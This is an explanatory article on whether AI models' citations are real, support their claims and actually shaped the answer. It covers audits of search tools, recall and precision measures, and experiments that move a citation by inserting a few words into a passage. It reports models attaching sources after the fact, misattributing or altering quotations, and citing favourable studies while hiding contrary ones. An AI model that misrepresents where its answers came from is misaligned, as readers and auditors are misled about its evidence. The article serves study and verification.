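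Fabricated works can get into the indexes. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Bienz and colleagues traced one fabricated conference citation to an unfinished text with empty figures. Someone had uploaded it to ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, on the day of the conference's submission deadline. A program should therefore look for a publisher's record of the work rather than accept a page that merely mentions the title.

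If the lookup finds the right work, the program can replace the model's title, authors and year with those in the official record. It shouldn't do this based on the DOI alone, because the model may have written the DOI of an unrelated article, and the replacement would then produce an accurate reference to the wrong work.

A developer who supplies the documents can avoid most of these checks. The schema can limit the citation field to those documents' identifiers, such as "doc1" to "doc8", and the program can add the bibliographic details. The model then can't cite a document that doesn't exist, though it can still pick the wrong one.

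## Do cited sources support the answer, and did the model use them?

Search makes fabricated citations much rarer, but a citation to a real document can still mislead. The document may not support the answer, or it may support an answer that the model produced without using it. Researchers call the second kind of citation unfaithful.

Suppose a model answers that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin, and cites a leaflet. There are four possible cases:

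| | The leaflet supports the answer | The leaflet does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depended on the leaflet | The model repeated the leaflet's warning | The model misread a warning about another drug |
| The answer did not depend on the leaflet | The answer came from training, and the model attached a leaflet that agrees | The answer came from training, and the model attached a leaflet that only mentions warfarin |

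A reader can open the cited leaflet to check whether it supports the answer. It is much harder to check whether the model used the leaflet, because a model that repeats the leaflet's warning and a model that answers first and then attaches a matching leaflet can produce the same record.

### Recall and precision in a four-sentence answer

Researchers measure support with two shares:

citation recall = claims fully backed by their citations ÷ all claims

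citation precision = citations that back their claim ÷ all citations

Both measures go back to a 2023 study of AI search engines by Liu and colleagues and a 2023 benchmark, ALCE, by Gao and colleagues.

Suppose a program supplies three documents. The first (doc1) is a leaflet on warfarin, doc2 is a leaflet on ibuprofen, and doc3 is a general guide to painkillers that doesn't mention warfarin. The model writes four sentences:

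| Sentence | Cites | Does the cited document back it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin slows blood clotting. | doc1 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding. | doc2 and doc3 | Yes, both do |
| Taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding. | doc3 | No, but doc1 would |
| Paracetamol is gentler on the stomach. | Nothing | No citation, but doc3 would |

Citations support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. The third sentence is true and matters most to the patient, but doc3, which it cites, doesn't mention warfarin. If doc1 contained a mistake, an answer that repeated it and cited doc1 would still count as supported, even though it was false.

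Both shares depend on what counts as a claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how long a character in a novel was in a coma. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from fetched documents.) The answer attaches five citations to "novel" and "the choice", which is the book's title, and none to "three months", the fact the user wanted. Precision would still be 100% if all five citations were right.

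A schema can avoid some of this by giving each value its own citation field. A single citation for a record with ten values is hard to grade, because the source may support only nine of them.

### Audits of search and research tools

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search tools and deep research agents. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields like medicine and meteorology. Software split each answer into statements and downloaded the listed sources. GPT-5 then judged whether each source supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgements in total.

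The table shows results from August 2025. The last column is more lenient than recall, because a relevant statement counts as unsupported only if none of the listed sources backs it. In the warfarin example, the share of unsupported statements would be zero.

| | Citation precision | Statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
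| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The exact percentages are doubtful. When two people repeated 100 of the judgements, their labels had a correlation of only 0.62 with GPT-5's. For yes-or-no labels that split about evenly, this corresponds to agreement in about 81% of cases. If the people were always right and GPT-5 erred equally often in both directions, the measured precision would be:

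measured precision = 0.81 × true precision + 0.19 × (1 − true precision)

A system whose citations were all correct would then score only 81%, barely more than GPT-5's deep research mode. GPT-5's ordinary search mode, which scored 31.4%, would have a true precision of about 20%. So the real difference between the two modes could be larger than the table suggests.

Some figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. An average Perplexity report had about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were correct at 58% precision. Only about seven of the statements were relevant to the question. If 97.5% of the relevant statements lacked support, nearly all the correct citations must belong to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant. The paper's text also gives Gemini's precision as 40.3% instead of 50.3%, and GPT-5's deep research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three measures,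 which may be a copying error. The audit is therefore better evidence that support varies widely between products than it is of the exact rate of support for any one product.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 replies, partly on whether the sources supported the claims, and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The share was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

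These percentages are shares of replies with at least one serious problem, so they can't be compared with citation precision. A reply with no sources also counted as a problem. The questions usually asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material, which may have led to some attributions the assistants wouldn't otherwise have made. In one reply about Elon Musk, Gemini attributed its information to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of it. The Radio France programme was real, but it was satire, and Gemini had altered a quotation from it.

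The assistants seem to have improved. On the BBC's own questions, the share of replies with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both this study and DeepTRACE, so newer products may do better.

In medicine, a test called SourceCheckup compared statements in models' replies with the sources they cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the test found working links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents. The article also discusses whether a source is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A small animal study might fully support a statement about a drug but still be a poor reason to take the drug.

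Automatic measures of support miss this problem unless researchers rate the sources separately, as *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) does with fact-checking databases and ratings of news outlets. Even a credible text can be a poor citation if it is a copy, because the reader doesn't reach the original publisher, even if the copy fully supports the answer. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles.

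### What it means for an answer to depend on a source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents says it is Berlin. A model could take the answer from that document and cite it. It could also produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite the document because it matches the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Post-rationalization can also lead a model to cite a document that doesn't support the answer, such as one that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

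Some systems are designed to write an answer first and then search for documents that support it, so their citations can't show where the answer came from, however well they support it.

A direct test of dependence is to remove the document and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) writes this as a formula, where c is the claim and d the document:

effect of d = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

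In a made-up example, "Berlin" might have a probability of 0.99 with the document and 0.98 without it, an effect of 0.01. The total on an invoice might have a probability of 0.97 with the invoice and almost zero without it, because the model has no other way to get the number.

A small effect doesn't prove that the model ignored the document, because the test measures whether the answer needed the document, which is not quite the same as whether the model used it. If two documents both state the answer, removing either one may change almost nothing, even if removing both would make the answer impossible. A model might also take "Berlin" from the document when it is there and from its training when it isn't.

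Changing the document is often more informative. Suppose a company's returns policy allows 30 days, and a developer changes this to 34 in a test copy. If the model answers "34 days", it took the number from the altered policy, but if it still answers "30 days" and cites that policy, the answer came from somewhere else. This test works with any provider because it needs only the model's replies. But it covers only the altered fact, and a model might take an unusual number from the document while relying on its training for more familiar facts.

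### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested a different requirement, that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change a citation if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again.

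When they added the phrase to a relevant passage that the model had not cited at all, the model cited it in 57% of cases. It did so in 55% of cases when the answer already cited the passage for something else, and in 12% when the passage was random. The researchers counted only the cases in which the same statement reappeared in the new answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total. *The Deterministic Horizon* presents the 57% as a finding about current RAG systems, but it comes from one model, one set of questions and one kind of passage.

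Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. Their prompt asked for exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. They took the longest sequence of four consecutive words in a sentence, measured by characters, and added it to the end of another passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

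Their main improvement is a control. The model might have cited the altered passage even without the added words, so they subtract the rate at which it does:

effect of the words = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

The second term is zero for passages that the original answer did not cite. Without the added words, the prompt is the same as the original, and the software always picks the most likely token, so the model gives the same answer again.

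The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked such passages, so the model cited them somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases without the added words, compared with 79% to 90% after the words were added. The high rate after the addition is therefore not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues found 55% for this kind of passage but had no such control, so some of that figure may come from citations that were there anyway.

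The table shows how often the citation moved to a relevant passage that the answer had not cited before. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
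| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That figure fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but on the third, QAMPARI, the original model's rate was about one in eleven.

These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+. The number of citations allowed may explain part of the difference. Command R+ could attach several citations to a statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allowed only one, so the new citation had to replace the old one.

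The three agents had learned to search and answer through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None did clearly better than the original model, and R-Search did clearly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points. This makes sense because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the model cites.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions. It could easily have missed a more moderate improvement, such as a fall from 14% to 11%. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages instead of running their own searches, so the result may not apply to normal use.

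Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation moves to the passage with the added words. This would probably make citations harder to shift in this way. But the model could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage and still answer from its training data, so researchers would need a different test to find out whether its answers depended more on the documents.

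### How much does a moved citation prove?

The test shows that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites. It doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Batman example, the model may well have based its answer on the article about Ledger and then picked the citation by matching words.

The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that always answers from its training will pass if it is good at finding a passage that matches the whole sentence, because its citations won't move. So the six citations in seven that stayed in place are not necessarily faithful. The rate at which citations moved measures how easily added words can mislead the model's choice of citation, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

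Khan and Bhuyan themselves also object that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions. The model was told to answer from the passages, and the altered passage did contain words from the answer. This objection is more convincing when the added words state the whole claim than when they break off after "plays the".

### Name matching inside Llama

With an open model, researchers can look for the computation that produces a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?". They told it to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

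Each question ran twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated fact of the same form. At the end of its answer, the model either opened a square bracket to begin a citation or ended the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket. They then copied activations from one run into the other and calculated how much of the difference this restored:

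share restored = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the unrelated document)

If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one and 1 after copying, the share is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5.

Many parts of the model contributed to the citation. Disrupting some components individually removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single component could restore most of it. The word "Uganda" in the question was particularly important. Copying the activations at that word alone could restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. This suggests that the model marks "Uganda" as a name it has already seen in the document, and that this mark later makes a citation more likely.

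The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the citation, though they should have been if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide to cite partly in parallel with producing the answer, rather than as a result of it.

They could also change the citations directly. A 20% amplification of the components that favour citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Weakening other components removed 9 of 13 unnecessary citations. On HotpotQA, amplification raised the share of questions with fully correct citations, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%. To be fully correct there, a citation has to name every document needed for the answer and no others.

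The design favours the conclusion about name matching, because the unrelated documents were about other subjects and a matching name was always enough to tell a relevant document from an irrelevant one. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model still cited it, there would be much stronger evidence that it follows a shallow rule. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one small model and did not trace how it produced the answer, so they can't say how often the answer came from the document.

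### When an unfaithful citation matters

A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany can confirm it in the cited document, so it doesn't matter where the model got the answer. The same is true of most facts that a reader can check against a single sentence in a reliable source.

Whether the model used the source matters more when the documents change. Suppose a model answers from its training that the maximum dose of a drug is 40 mg, and cites a hospital guideline that gives the same figure. Its citation precision is perfect. If the hospital then lowers the maximum to 30 mg, the model may still answer "40 mg" and cite the new guideline. Changing the number in a test copy of the guideline would have revealed this risk, but checking whether the old guideline supported the answer would not.

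Unfaithful citations can also hide contrary evidence. Suppose a search returns nine studies finding that a treatment doesn't work and one finding that it does. A model that starts from the answer that the treatment works can cite only the favourable study, and the citation will support the sentence. The reader would have to see the other nine to notice the omission. DeepTRACE found a related problem with debate questions, where 55% to 95% of the answers from the systems in the table argued for only one side. This shows why checking each citation separately isn't enough, but it doesn't prove post-rationalization, because a model can also write a one-sided answer from one-sided sources.

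A third case is an audit, such as when a bank has to explain why it refused a loan or a company has to remove every answer that relied on a withdrawn report. Both need to know which documents affected the result, and a citation that supports the answer can't show that. Wallat and colleagues also point to law and medicine, where documents are so complex that readers may struggle to judge whether a source supports the answer and may take the citation as a sign that the model has read the source properly.

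### Features that return exact passages

Some providers offer a citation feature for documents that the developer supplies. The model marks which passage goes with a statement, and the software returns that passage with the answer. If the software copies the passage from the document instead of having the model write it out, the model can't invent it. The reader also has much less to check than with a link to a 40-page report.

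An exact passage guarantees only that the document contains those words. In the Batman example, software could have returned "Heath Ledger plays the" as an exact passage from the altered plot summary. A built-in citation feature may also add citations after the model has drafted its answer. According to Wallat and colleagues, Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with citations. It has access to the documents throughout.

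Anthropic's Citations feature does not work with a JSON schema, but a developer can first ask for a cited answer in prose and then convert it into a record in a second call. The second call generates the citation fields as ordinary text, so a program should compare them with the citations from the first call.

Another option is to put a quotation field in the schema and check it with code. In this invented record, the quotation comes first, so the model has the evidence in front of it when it writes the answer:

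```json
{
  "source": "doc1",
  "quote": "Ibuprofen increases the risk of serious bleeding in people taking warfarin.",
  "answer": "No. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding."
}
```

The program searches doc1 for the quotation and rejects the record if it isn't there. The order of the fields makes the answer more likely to depend on the quotation, but doesn't ensure that it does. A model that would have given the same answer anyway can pick a quotation to match, especially if it has reasoned about the question before starting the record.

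An exact quotation can also mislead. If a leaflet says "There is no evidence that short courses are safe", the words "short courses are safe" would pass the search. To prevent this, the program can number the sentences in each document and have the schema accept only those numbers, such as "doc1-14". The program then copies the whole sentence into the record. For long documents, the list of numbers may be too long for a schema, in which case the developer would have to select the relevant pages first.

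The program still has to check whether the sentence supports the answer. A separate model call can compare the two without seeing the rest of the record, which is how DeepTRACE measured support. Since GPT-5's judgements in that study agreed only moderately with people's, a developer should have a person check a sample, including citations that the model accepted.
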